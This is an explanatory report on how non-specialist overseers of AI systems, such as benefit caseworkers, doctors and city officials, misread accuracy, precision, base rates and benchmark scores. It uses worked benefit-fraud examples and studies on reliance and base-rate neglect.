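# How non-specialist overseers misread AI performance figures, and what improves their judgment

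## Who oversees AI systems and what the numbers mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means making a person responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong and stepping in. Hospitals, welfare offices, courts, schools and employers use AI systems to read scans, rank applications, flag suspicious claims and draft text. An overseer is anyone who must judge whether to rely on an AI system or one of its outputs. Overseers in these settings are often non-specialists, meaning that they have no training in evaluating AI, however expert they are in their own work as doctors, judges or caseworkers.

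These overseers must judge AI systems mostly by numbers, such as an accuracy, an error rate, a rate of "hallucinations" (falsehoods that a language model presents as fact), or a confidence score beside a single answer. Such numbers are easy to misread, as psychologists showed with doctors and medical tests well before the present AI systems existed. The practical questions are how a misread figure affects the overseer's decision, and whether presenting the figure or organising the review differently leads to a better one.

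### Reviewers and approvers

Some overseers are reviewers, who check single outputs. Examples are a caseworker who opens a benefit claim that a fraud tool has flagged, a doctor who reads a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed, and a teacher who looks at an essay that a detector has labelled machine-written. Others are approvers, who make decisions about a whole system, such as a manager who buys it, an official who authorises it, or a hospital board that votes to keep it. Approvers may never see an individual case.

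*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for systems already in use. "Real-time" overseers correct or override one output at a time, while "systemic" and "compliance" overseers often work from aggregate data gathered over days or weeks and can have a system retrained or restricted. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading for one patient, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. One person can hold more than one role. The radiologist who corrects a reading may also report a pattern of bad readings to the people who can suspend the tool.

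People who approve AI systems usually have only reported numbers to go on. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study of employees in seven US local governments, found that cities had to sign a contract before they could access AI systems behind a vendor's paywall. Buyers therefore rely on the vendor's figures, which typically come from tests on the vendor's own private data, so products are hard to compare. One privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard statistic and then not knowing how to judge it: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

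Overseers often receive no performance figure. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed "FactSheets", forms in which US public agencies ask AI vendors 23 open questions. In 21 of the 39, the vendor reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a value. Others gave a score, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. Some answered the question about performance with time saved on writing reports, which is useful to know but doesn't measure how often the reports are right.

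Hospitals are in a somewhat better position, since many test what they buy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that the most common source of their predictive models was the company that supplies their electronic health records. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of the hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models. The remaining hospitals will often be unable to tell their boards how a model performs on their own patients.

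Reviewers, by contrast, need numbers to decide how closely to check each flag. A caseworker can seldom tell from a flag alone whether it is right, so they rely on how often flags are right in general, or on their impression of this. Some reviewers also get a number with every case, like the haemorrhage-probability score in Gaube and colleagues' radiology example.

An office can withhold a model's score from the person reviewing the case. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for advance benefit payments that carry a high risk of fraud, and a member of staff then approves or declines each one. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model produced the referral. DWP also mixes in ordinary requests as a control group. Withholding the score keeps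 the reviewer from relying on it, but someone still has to decide whether the model is worth keeping, and that person is told that it is "around 3 times more effective" than a random sample at identifying fraud risk.

That figure is hard to use without knowing how often staff turn down requests in the random sample. DWP calculates it by comparing staff decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on the random sample. If staff turn down 1 in 100 requests in the random sample, three times better means they turn down 3 in 100 flagged ones. If they turn down 20 in 100, it means 60. An approver would think differently about those two tools, even though both would be described as three times better.

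### Ten thousand benefit claims

An invented example makes the usual measures concrete. A tool screens 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent and 9,900 are honest. It flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and leaves 95% of the honest ones alone. Every claim then falls into one of four groups:

| | Tool flags the claim | Tool passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
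| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Engineers call this table a confusion matrix and its cells true positives (the 90), false negatives (the 10), false positives (the 495) and true negatives (the 9,405). Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, found that lay people have trouble reading the table in its standard form. They also note that many other measures of error are based on these four counts. The common measures are all fractions of the counts, with different denominators.

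| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are fraudulent | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that the tool gets right | 90 + 9,405 of 10,000, or about 95% |
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | Share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of honest claims that the tool leaves unflagged | 9,405 of 9,900, or 95% |
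| False positive rate | Share of honest claims that the tool flags anyway | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
| Positive predictive value (also called precision) | Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 90 out of 90 + 495 |

The false positive rate is always one minus the specificity, so a vendor who gives one has given the other. The more important distinction is between sensitivity and positive predictive value, which both have the 90 caught frauds as their numerator. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags, while positive predictive value is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim needs the positive predictive value, which cannot be calculated from sensitivity and specificity without the base rate.

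Readers can use the same table to interpret real figures. DWP runs another tool that flags messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm, so that staff answer them sooner. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, gives a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3% for 2024. This means the tool flagged about 80 of every 100 urgent messages, and about 15 of every 100 messages it flagged were urgent. A reader who saw only the recall would not know that most flagged messages were not urgent. The department adds that "low precision is expected for this rare outcome", which is correct because the base rate is low.

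Most of the table is missing for the advances model. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports a letter in which the department's most senior official told members of Parliament that, over three years, staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk. That number belongs in the same cell as the 90. To calculate the positive predictive value, Parliament would also need the number of flagged requests that staff approved, and to calculate the sensitivity it would need the number of frauds that the model missed. Trendall's account of the letter gives neither, and DWP has withheld the scale of the model's use from its public record.

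All four counts also assume that somebody knows which claims are fraudulent. That is given in the invented example, but in practice evaluators have to use a stand-in. For the advances model, the stand-in is a staff member's decision to decline. For COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their likelihood of re-offending, Shen and colleagues used data that counted a person as having re-offended if police arrested them again within two years. For the urgent-message tool, staff flags served as the correct answers during development, but staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so an urgent message without those words could be recorded as non-urgent. If DWP scored the tool against labels of this kind, the score would leave out some of the urgent messages it missed, and the true recall would be lower than 79.7%.

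### Where the threshold sits

The four counts describe a tool at one setting. Most such tools compute a score for each case and flag the cases whose score passes a threshold that people choose.

Suppose the benefit tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 and produces the counts above when it flags everything over 70. If the office lowers the threshold to 50, the tool might catch 97 of the 100 frauds but flag 1,500 honest claims instead of 495. At 90, it might flag only 100 honest claims but catch only 60 frauds. The software is the same in all three cases, but as the threshold rises, its sensitivity falls from 97% to 90% to 60% and its false positive rate falls from about 15% to 5% to 1%. A better tool can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but for any given tool, fewer missed cases mean more false alarms.

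This is why a sensitivity quoted alone means little. Any vendor can reach 100% by flagging every claim.

COMPAS shows how much error counts can depend on the cut-off an analyst chooses. It gives scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In its 2016 analysis, the news organisation ProPublica treated every score above 4 as "high risk", including the medium band, and Shen and colleagues did the same. Counting only scores above 7 as high risk would have given that label to fewer people who did not re-offend, but would have missed more of those who did.

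The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a non-specialist may well know more about that than the engineer. With messages about possible harm, an unnecessary flag takes some of a caseworker's reading time, while a missed message could do far more damage. A precision of 15.3% may therefore be quite acceptable, particularly as staff still read the unflagged messages in the ordinary course of work. The burden of a false alarm about fraud falls on the claimant. DWP reports that the median delay is one day longer for people whom the advances model flags and staff then approve than for people approved automatically. That is a short delay, but these people are asking for money to live on until their first payment.

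### Relying on AI appropriately

Good figures are useful only if they change the overseer's behaviour, so experimenters measure behaviour. Reliance is whether a person follows or overrides AI advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. A caseworker may distrust a tool and follow it anyway because the queue is long.

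Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, sometimes because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated advice without checking it adequately. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct advice. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gets 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions right. Someone who always follows it gets 7 right, and someone who always overrides it gets 3. To get more than 7 right, a person needs some ability to tell good advice from bad.

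Sometimes an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that the best policy is then to always follow the AI if it does better than the person on average, and never follow it if it does worse. The reviewer must therefore choose entirely on the basis of the system's reported performance. A misread number does the most damage here, because nothing in the individual case can correct it.

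Where errors are detectable, the usual experiment has two steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from this:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

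Suppose a caseworker judges 100 claims and the tool gives a different answer on 30. The tool is right on 20 of those, and the caseworker switches to its answer on 12 of the 20, so relative AI reliance is 60%. The caseworker is right on the other 10 and keeps the original answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%. A perfect score is 100% on both.

The ratios exclude the 70 claims on which the caseworker and the tool agreed from the start. If the caseworker thinks a claim is honest and the tool passes it, a final answer of "honest" doesn't show whether the tool had any influence. Including such cases can be badly misleading. Imagine a caseworker who never looks at the tool and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tool is right. Their answers will match 80% of the tool's correct outputs, so by a simple count they "followed" correct advice 80% of the time, but their relative AI reliance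 is zero. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude the occasional case in which someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, since it is doubtful whether this counts as reliance on anything. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a later experiment that adopted the two ratios, restricts them to cases of initial disagreement, on the same grounds.

Schemmer and colleagues' results show why the two ratios need to be read together. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right on half of the reviews. (The experimenters chose the reviews to produce that rate; the underlying model was 86% accurate.) Among those who got advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. They therefore switched to right advice about 30% of the time and gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time.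 Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but such similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. Among those who also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict, the rates were about 39% and 31%, a wider gap but still not a large one.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took the person's initial answer into account, as the two ratios do, while another ten used the older method of counting only how often the final answer followed correct or incorrect advice. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience, so the results may apply only loosely to a radiologist or a benefits officer.

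Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgment before seeing the AI's output. Asking them for one can change the outcome, because people tend to anchor on their first answer. When a caseworker opens a claim that the tool has already flagged, the office cannot tell what the caseworker would have decided without the flag. It can still count how often staff follow or override the tool and, once the truth about a claim comes out, how often they were right to.

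## How people read a stated accuracy figure

The benefit-screening tool described above classifies 9,495 of 10,000 claims correctly (90 fraudulent and 9,405 honest), an accuracy of 94.95%. A rule that flags nobody gets all 9,900 honest claims right and all 100 fraudulent ones wrong, so its accuracy is 99%. An office that chose by accuracy alone would choose this rule over the tool and catch no fraud.

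This happens because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate sets the weights:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{specificity}$$

The tool's accuracy is (0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.95) = 0.9495, so specificity gets 99 times as much weight as sensitivity. If the tool caught only 45 of the 100 frauds instead of 90, its accuracy would fall only from 94.95% to 94.5%, and an approver who watched only that number would probably think nothing had changed.

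Now suppose that 40% of claims were fraudulent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would be 93% accurate, while flagging nobody would be only 60% accurate. The tool's accuracy is slightly lower than before, but it is now 33 points above that of flagging nobody instead of four points below. An approver who knows the base rate can make this comparison without the vendor's help.

Two tools with the same accuracy can perform very differently, because accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A tool that catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 90 honest claims makes 100 errors. A tool that flags no claims also makes 100 errors, because it misses every fraud, so both tools are 99% accurate.

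### Which errors people tolerate

People don't usually count the two kinds of error equally. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, built a survey to measure how they weigh them. Participants read about an imagined system and then rated 16 versions of its track record, each written as counts. For example, a home electricity monitor recognised the clothes dryer on 8 of the 10 occasions someone used it, and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running. From the ratings, the researchers estimated a weight α for each system, using the score

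$$\text{precision}^{\alpha} \times \text{recall}^{1-\alpha}$$

An α of 0.5 means people care equally about precision and recall. Below 0.5, they care more about recall, so they would rather have false alarms than miss something.

One of the imagined systems was a burglar alarm that recognises members of the household. When a stranger comes in, one version texts the owner and the other calls the police. Among the 24 people assigned to judge both, α was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call. That difference can reverse which of two alarms scores higher, even when their detection performance stays the same. An alarm that catches every intruder but is wrong half the times it goes off scores 0.75 with text messages and 0.69 with police calls. One that is never wrong when it goes off but misses half the intruders scores 0.67 with text messages and 0.72 with police calls. The sample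 was small and the police estimate is compatible with equal weighting, but the difference between the two versions was clearer.

Kay and colleagues asked 22 people about rain forecasts in Seattle, and 88% thought unexpected rain was worse than forecast rain that never came. The participants also rated both imagined forecasts and the ones they really used, and accuracy affected their ratings of the real forecasts less. People may therefore care more about an accuracy figure when a survey shows it to them than when they are using the system in daily life.

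An approver therefore can't judge whether 85% is good enough without knowing which errors make up the other 15% and what the office does when the tool flags someone. A fraud flag that prompts a second look at a form is more like the text message, and one that stops a payment is more like the call to the police.

### How much weight people give a percentage

Even when readers know what an accuracy figure refers to, they may not take it at face value. Research on gambling found this long ago. People choosing between gambles tend to treat a high probability as if it were lower, and a low one as if it were higher. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described the pattern with a weighting function:

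$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision, and γ sets how strong the distortion is. When γ = 1, there is no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.61 for gambles that could win money.

For a 90% chance of winning, raising 0.9 to the power 0.61 gives 0.938, and raising 0.1 to the same power gives 0.245. Their sum, 1.183, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.318. Dividing 0.938 by 1.318 gives 0.71, so the 90% chance gets the weight of a 71% chance taken at face value. The same calculation gives a 10% chance a weight of about 19%.

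Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function implies that people would undervalue high accuracies and overvalue very low ones if they treated a stated accuracy like the odds of a gamble. With their γ, a 90% accurate tool would count as 71% accurate and a 60% accurate one as 47%, so the 30-point difference would look like 24 points. Wording could also change how accurate a tool seems. "Correct 80%" would count as 61% correct, while "incorrect 20%" would count as 26% incorrect, or 74% correct.

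Choosing between gambles resembles some of an approver's decisions, such as choosing between two products with different stated accuracies. It is less like reviewing, because a gambler has only the odds to consider and cannot change the outcome through skill. A reviewer has an opinion about the case, can look at the evidence, and must decide whether the AI's answer is better than their own.

An experiment with a real task suggests that this comparison matters more than the discounting. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had historically been about 76% accurate. They got 37.0% of difficult questions right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanations. If the AI did about as well on these questions as it had in the past, they would have gotten around 76% right by copying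 its answers.

Discounting can't explain much of that shortfall. The formula turns 76% into about 58%, which is still far better than 37%, so anyone who knew both numbers should have copied the AI nearly every time. More likely, participants didn't realise how often they were wrong themselves. The experiment was small (its statistics imply about 27 people), but the gap is large.

### When people also see the system work

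Overseers who use a system for a while also have their own experience of how often it is right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how people combine that experience with the stated accuracy figure.

In the first, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then switch. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier data set. The researchers had trained four models that reached those scores and picked cases on which all four gave the same answers, so every participant saw identical advice. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own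 score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen appeared, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. After the screen, it explained about 1.4%, so experience had displaced most of its effect. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference at either stage.

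The stated accuracy figure had a modest effect considering how much participants stood to gain from the model's advice. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model in the first half, so most would have scored higher by always following it. Yet when their first answer differed from the model's, participants in every group kept their own at least 40% of the time on average, in both halves.

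After the feedback screen, agreement with the model rose in all ten groups, even those that had read "95%" and had just learned that the real score was 80%. Yin and colleagues think participants compared the model's score with their own, which was lower, rather than with the claim. Comparing it with the claim should have made those groups more sceptical. This explanation fits the 2026 experiment, in which nobody could make good use of "76%" without knowing their own score of 37%.

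A bad enough record did override the stated figure. In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its score in the first half was 55% or 100%. After a perfect first half, participants who had read "90%" still followed the model more than those who had read "60%". After a first half of 55%, there was no detectable difference in how much the two groups followed it. Disregarding the 90% claim seems sensible, at least for the cases those participants saw, because a tool that is really right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 tries.

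In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first half of its predictions right, and then everyone saw the same second half. Those who had seen a better first half followed the model more, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy still had an effect, even among people who had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues put this down to the wider gap between the two stated figures, which were now 50% and 90%.

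However, a sample of twenty cases can be misleading. A tool that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 out of 20 right, so one caseworker may see 65% accuracy and another 95%. Yin and colleagues warn that people could come to distrust an accurate model because its first few predictions happened to be poor.

Experience can also mislead people about which cases a system gets right. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) measured how hard people found 414 questions from an international school test in mathematics and science, then gave the same questions to the version of ChatGPT available at the time. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the human participants, but how hard people found a question did not predict whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly. People still expected it to do well on questions humans find easy and badly on questions humans find hard,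 even after seeing many of its results. A caseworker who reasons this way will stop checking simple claims after seeing a tool handle a complicated one correctly.

The order in which an AI gets things right and wrong also matters. In Freel, Pias and colleagues' *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), 364 people watched an AI sort 14 images, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. In most groups the AI made one mistake, a false alarm, which made it about 93% accurate. The researchers varied whether the mistake was serious or minor and whether it came first, last or in between. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

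Average trust was 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that a late mistake does extra damage to trust when it is serious weakened (p = 0.08).

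Trusting a system less after a serious mistake is reasonable, since accuracy doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. The effect of timing has no such justification, because an AI that errs on the fourteenth image is no worse than one that errs on the first. Freel and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this effect by arranging a sequence of outputs to end well, and a vendor could presumably do the same in a sales demonstration. However, they measured only the trust people reported, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the AI less.

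### Benchmark scores in Amsterdam's city government

People who approve language models often see accuracy reported as a benchmark score, the share of questions in a standard test that a model answers correctly. The City of Amsterdam studied how its own staff deal with such scores. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 staff members, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers.

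The interviewees found public rankings of models hard to use and could not connect a score to their own work. Technical staff had the same difficulty and were unfamiliar with well-known tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An official who reads that a model scored 88% on MMLU can't tell whether that is good, or whether the model will write a decent letter to a resident. Interviewees also said they would be tempted by raw scores to pick the top-scoring model, even if another would do the job equally well and suit the city better in other ways, such as energy use or bias.

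Someone who can't interpret a score of 88% can still see that it is higher than 86%, so it is tempting to compare scores. But Samson and colleagues say that a difference of one percentage point is rarely relevant to a government's decision. Many of their own tests also use only about 100 questions per benchmark, too few to establish such a difference by counting correct answers.

The city responded with a public overview of more than 30 models that replaces quality scores with ratings from 1 to 5. It separately rates factuality (how often a model answers knowledge questions correctly) and honesty (how often it admits that it cannot or should not answer). The overview also covers cost, energy use and four kinds of bias.

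Coarse ratings remove some differences that readers might overinterpret. GPT-5 scored 0.76 on factuality and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.71, and both get a rating of 4. Separate ratings also make it harder to take one score as a verdict on the whole model. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score of all the models tested but the lowest honesty score, 0.14, which gives it a rating of 1. An official who saw only the factuality ranking would have chosen the model least likely to admit its limits in the city's test. The researchers ran models with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, so the ratings may not reflect how the models perform when staff use them.

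Nobody seems to have tested whether officials understand the ratings. An advisory board of nine city experts checked the overview before publication, but they had helped choose what to measure. Samson and colleagues describe no experiment in which other staff interpreted the ratings or used them to choose a model. A 4 for factuality is easier to read than 0.71, but an official could still take it to mean that four in five letters will be free of errors. The researchers warn that reducing something like honesty to one number may encourage simplistic conclusions, and they recommend using the overview only to draw up a shortlist.

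Simpler ratings also can't supply information that the original test never collected. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for their own organisations without evidence of how the system behaves there, and that dashboards and training can't make up for the missing evidence. They are promoting their own programme of real-world trials, and their paper doesn't test whether the trials' results lead to better decisions. Still, their argument fits what the Amsterdam interviewees said they wanted to know, which was how a model would do on their own task. A rating based on an exam score can't show this.

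### Same accuracy, different answers

An organisation can test a system on its own task and still learn less from the accuracy figure than it might expect. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from members of Parliament to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups that a public body might reasonably choose, including some that gave the model examples to follow and some that asked it to reason before answering. An answer counted as correct if it matched the topic human coders had chosen.

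The eight set-ups had similar accuracy, from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But they got partly different questions right. Different set-ups gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions, and on 17.9%, at least one set-up matched the human coders and at least one did not. An approver who saw only the eight scores would miss this and conclude that the choice of set-up hardly mattered.

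Some of this variation occurred even when the set-up stayed the same. When Yorke ran the default version five times, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. These repeat runs came five months after the main experiment, and the provider may have changed the model in between, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the 24.3% came from the set-ups.

Whether the differences matter depends on how the office uses the labels. The five most common topics were the same under every set-up, so a broad summary of what Parliament discussed would have changed little. But the two largest topics changed places in three set-ups, and a single question could be labelled quite differently. One MP asked about a financially troubled refuge for women facing domestic violence. The human coders and five of the set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose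 social welfare. Both labels are defensible, so some of the model's "errors" are disagreements with a human judgment that could have gone the other way.

Yorke then showed how easily an evaluator can raise the score. Dropping every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed left 908 of 1,199 (one answer was missing) and raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Accuracy rose because the disputed questions were the difficult ones. The published figures imply that the default set-up got only about 40% of them right.

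The 79.0% figure doesn't describe how the system does on the disputed questions, which the office will still have to classify once the system is in use. Leaving them out can sound like good practice because people naturally want a test made of clear examples, so an approver should ask how many cases the evaluators left out, and why. Agreement between set-ups also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. On 191 of the 908 remaining questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders had chosen another.

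In the last test, Yorke examined a common safeguard, sending uncertain outputs to a person. The rule flagged any output whose score, based on the model's internal probabilities, fell below 0.99. Under the default set-up, it flagged 36.0% of outputs and the rest were 83.6% accurate, so it was catching many of the mistakes. When the set-up made the model reason step by step first, the rule flagged 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, almost the same as the 68.5% for all outputs. Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

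The low number of flags may be partly technical. When a model reasons before it answers, Yorke's procedure could pick up the score before the final label, so few flags don't prove that the model was more confident in its answers. An organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, because the accuracy would look normal. Of 1,200 outputs, the rule would send about 11 to reviewers under one set-up and about 490 under another. In both cases, the organisation could tell its board that the system is about 70% accurate and that staff check every uncertain answer.

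## Why most flagged cases can be false alarms

The invented benefit tool catches 90% of frauds and correctly clears 95% of honest claims, yet only 90 of the 585 claims it flags are fraudulent, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Most of its flags are false alarms because honest claims are so common. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, but that is 495 claims, more than five times the number of frauds it catches.

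Someone who has the rates but not the counts can get the same answer from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

Fraudulent claims that are flagged make up 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of all claims. Honest claims that are flagged make up 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Flagged claims therefore total 0.0585 of all claims, and the fraudulent share of them is 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154, or about 15%.

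The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. This makes the odds for a flagged claim 18 to 99, or about 15% again. The multiplier depends on the tool, while the starting odds depend on the office. With this tool, flags are right more often than wrong only when more than about 1 claim in 19 is fraudulent.

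A system with a positive predictive value of 15% can still be useful. Staff who open the 585 flagged claims will find 90 of the 100 frauds, compared with about six if they open 585 claims at random.

### The same tool with a different base rate

Suppose the tool screens 10,000 claims in each case, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and only the share of fraudulent claims changes.

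| Base rate | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 500 | about 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | about 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 250 | about 95% |

The last row should worry anyone who buys software based on a vendor's figures. A vendor that tests its tool on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims can truthfully report a precision of 95%, but an office where 1% of claims are fraudulent will get 15% from the same software. Precision measured in one population doesn't apply to another with a different base rate. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to hold across populations, though they can change too, for instance if fraudsters are more careful in one place than in another.

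The base rate can also change within the same location. Steib, Krauss and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, give the example of a police officer who notices that positive breathalyser results are correct more often in the early hours of New Year's Day. The device hasn't changed, but more of the drivers are drunk. A benefit office could instead see its base rate fall. If it pilots a tool on claims that staff already find suspicious, most flags may be right, but most may be wrong once it extends the tool to every claim.

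When the condition is rare, a lower false positive rate raises positive predictive value much more than higher sensitivity does. If the benefit tool caught all 100 frauds instead of 90, the value would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims instead of 5%, the value would rise to 48%.

### How people misread a flag

Two mistakes are common. One is to read the sensitivity as the positive predictive value and conclude that 90% of the tool's flags are right. The other is to subtract the false positive rate from 100% and conclude that 95% are right. Both are forms of base-rate neglect, because they ignore the share of claims that are fraudulent.

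In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe how people can also make this error by assuming, without noticing, that the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with. For the benefit tool, this assumption also gives about 95% (last row of the table), so a reader's wrong answer doesn't always reveal how they reached it.

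In a classic 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues questioned 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians at four Harvard teaching hospitals. They asked how likely a person was to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people after testing positive on a test with a 5% false positive rate. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) reports that only 18% of the participants got it right. The question didn't mention sensitivity, so participants had to assume that the test caught every case. This omission doesn't justify a high answer, because a less sensitive test would make the true figure even lower.

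Later studies of doctors found similar results. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a study at a single hospital in which Manrai and colleagues posed a problem whose answer was again about 2%. The most common answer was 95%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites another study, in which 95 of 100 physicians put the positive predictive value of screening mammography at 70–80%, when it was 7.8%. Their answers are close to the sensitivity of about 80% given for mammography in textbook versions of the problem, so these physicians may have made the first mistake and the doctors in Manrai's study the second.

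The error can mislead patients. The same paper cites research on AIDS counsellors, half of whom told low-risk clients that a positive test meant they were certainly infected.

Very few people solve such problems when the numbers are given as percentages. Steib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved them, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites 10% for clinicians. Psychologists disagree about whether the cause is people's reasoning or the percentage format.

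Doctors who fail this calculation may still use base rates at work. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* studied how physicians interpreted tests they had ordered for their own patients. When they had thought disease unlikely, or had ordered the test mainly to reassure the patient, they tended to treat an abnormal result as normal and do nothing more. These doctors were using their own expectations about an individual patient, which is easier than applying a written prevalence figure. An overseer of a new AI tool may have no such expectations, especially if the tool screens people who would not otherwise have been examined.

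People can also have a rough sense of how the base rate affects a result without being able to calculate the effect. Steib and colleagues gave 229 student teachers of mathematics two problems with diagrams that already contained the relevant counts, but only 45% of their calculations of the positive predictive value were right. The students then judged whether the value would rise, fall or stay the same if one of the inputs changed. They were right 68% of the time about the base rate and 71% about sensitivity, but only 53% about the false positive rate. Guessing would be right 33% of the time for each.

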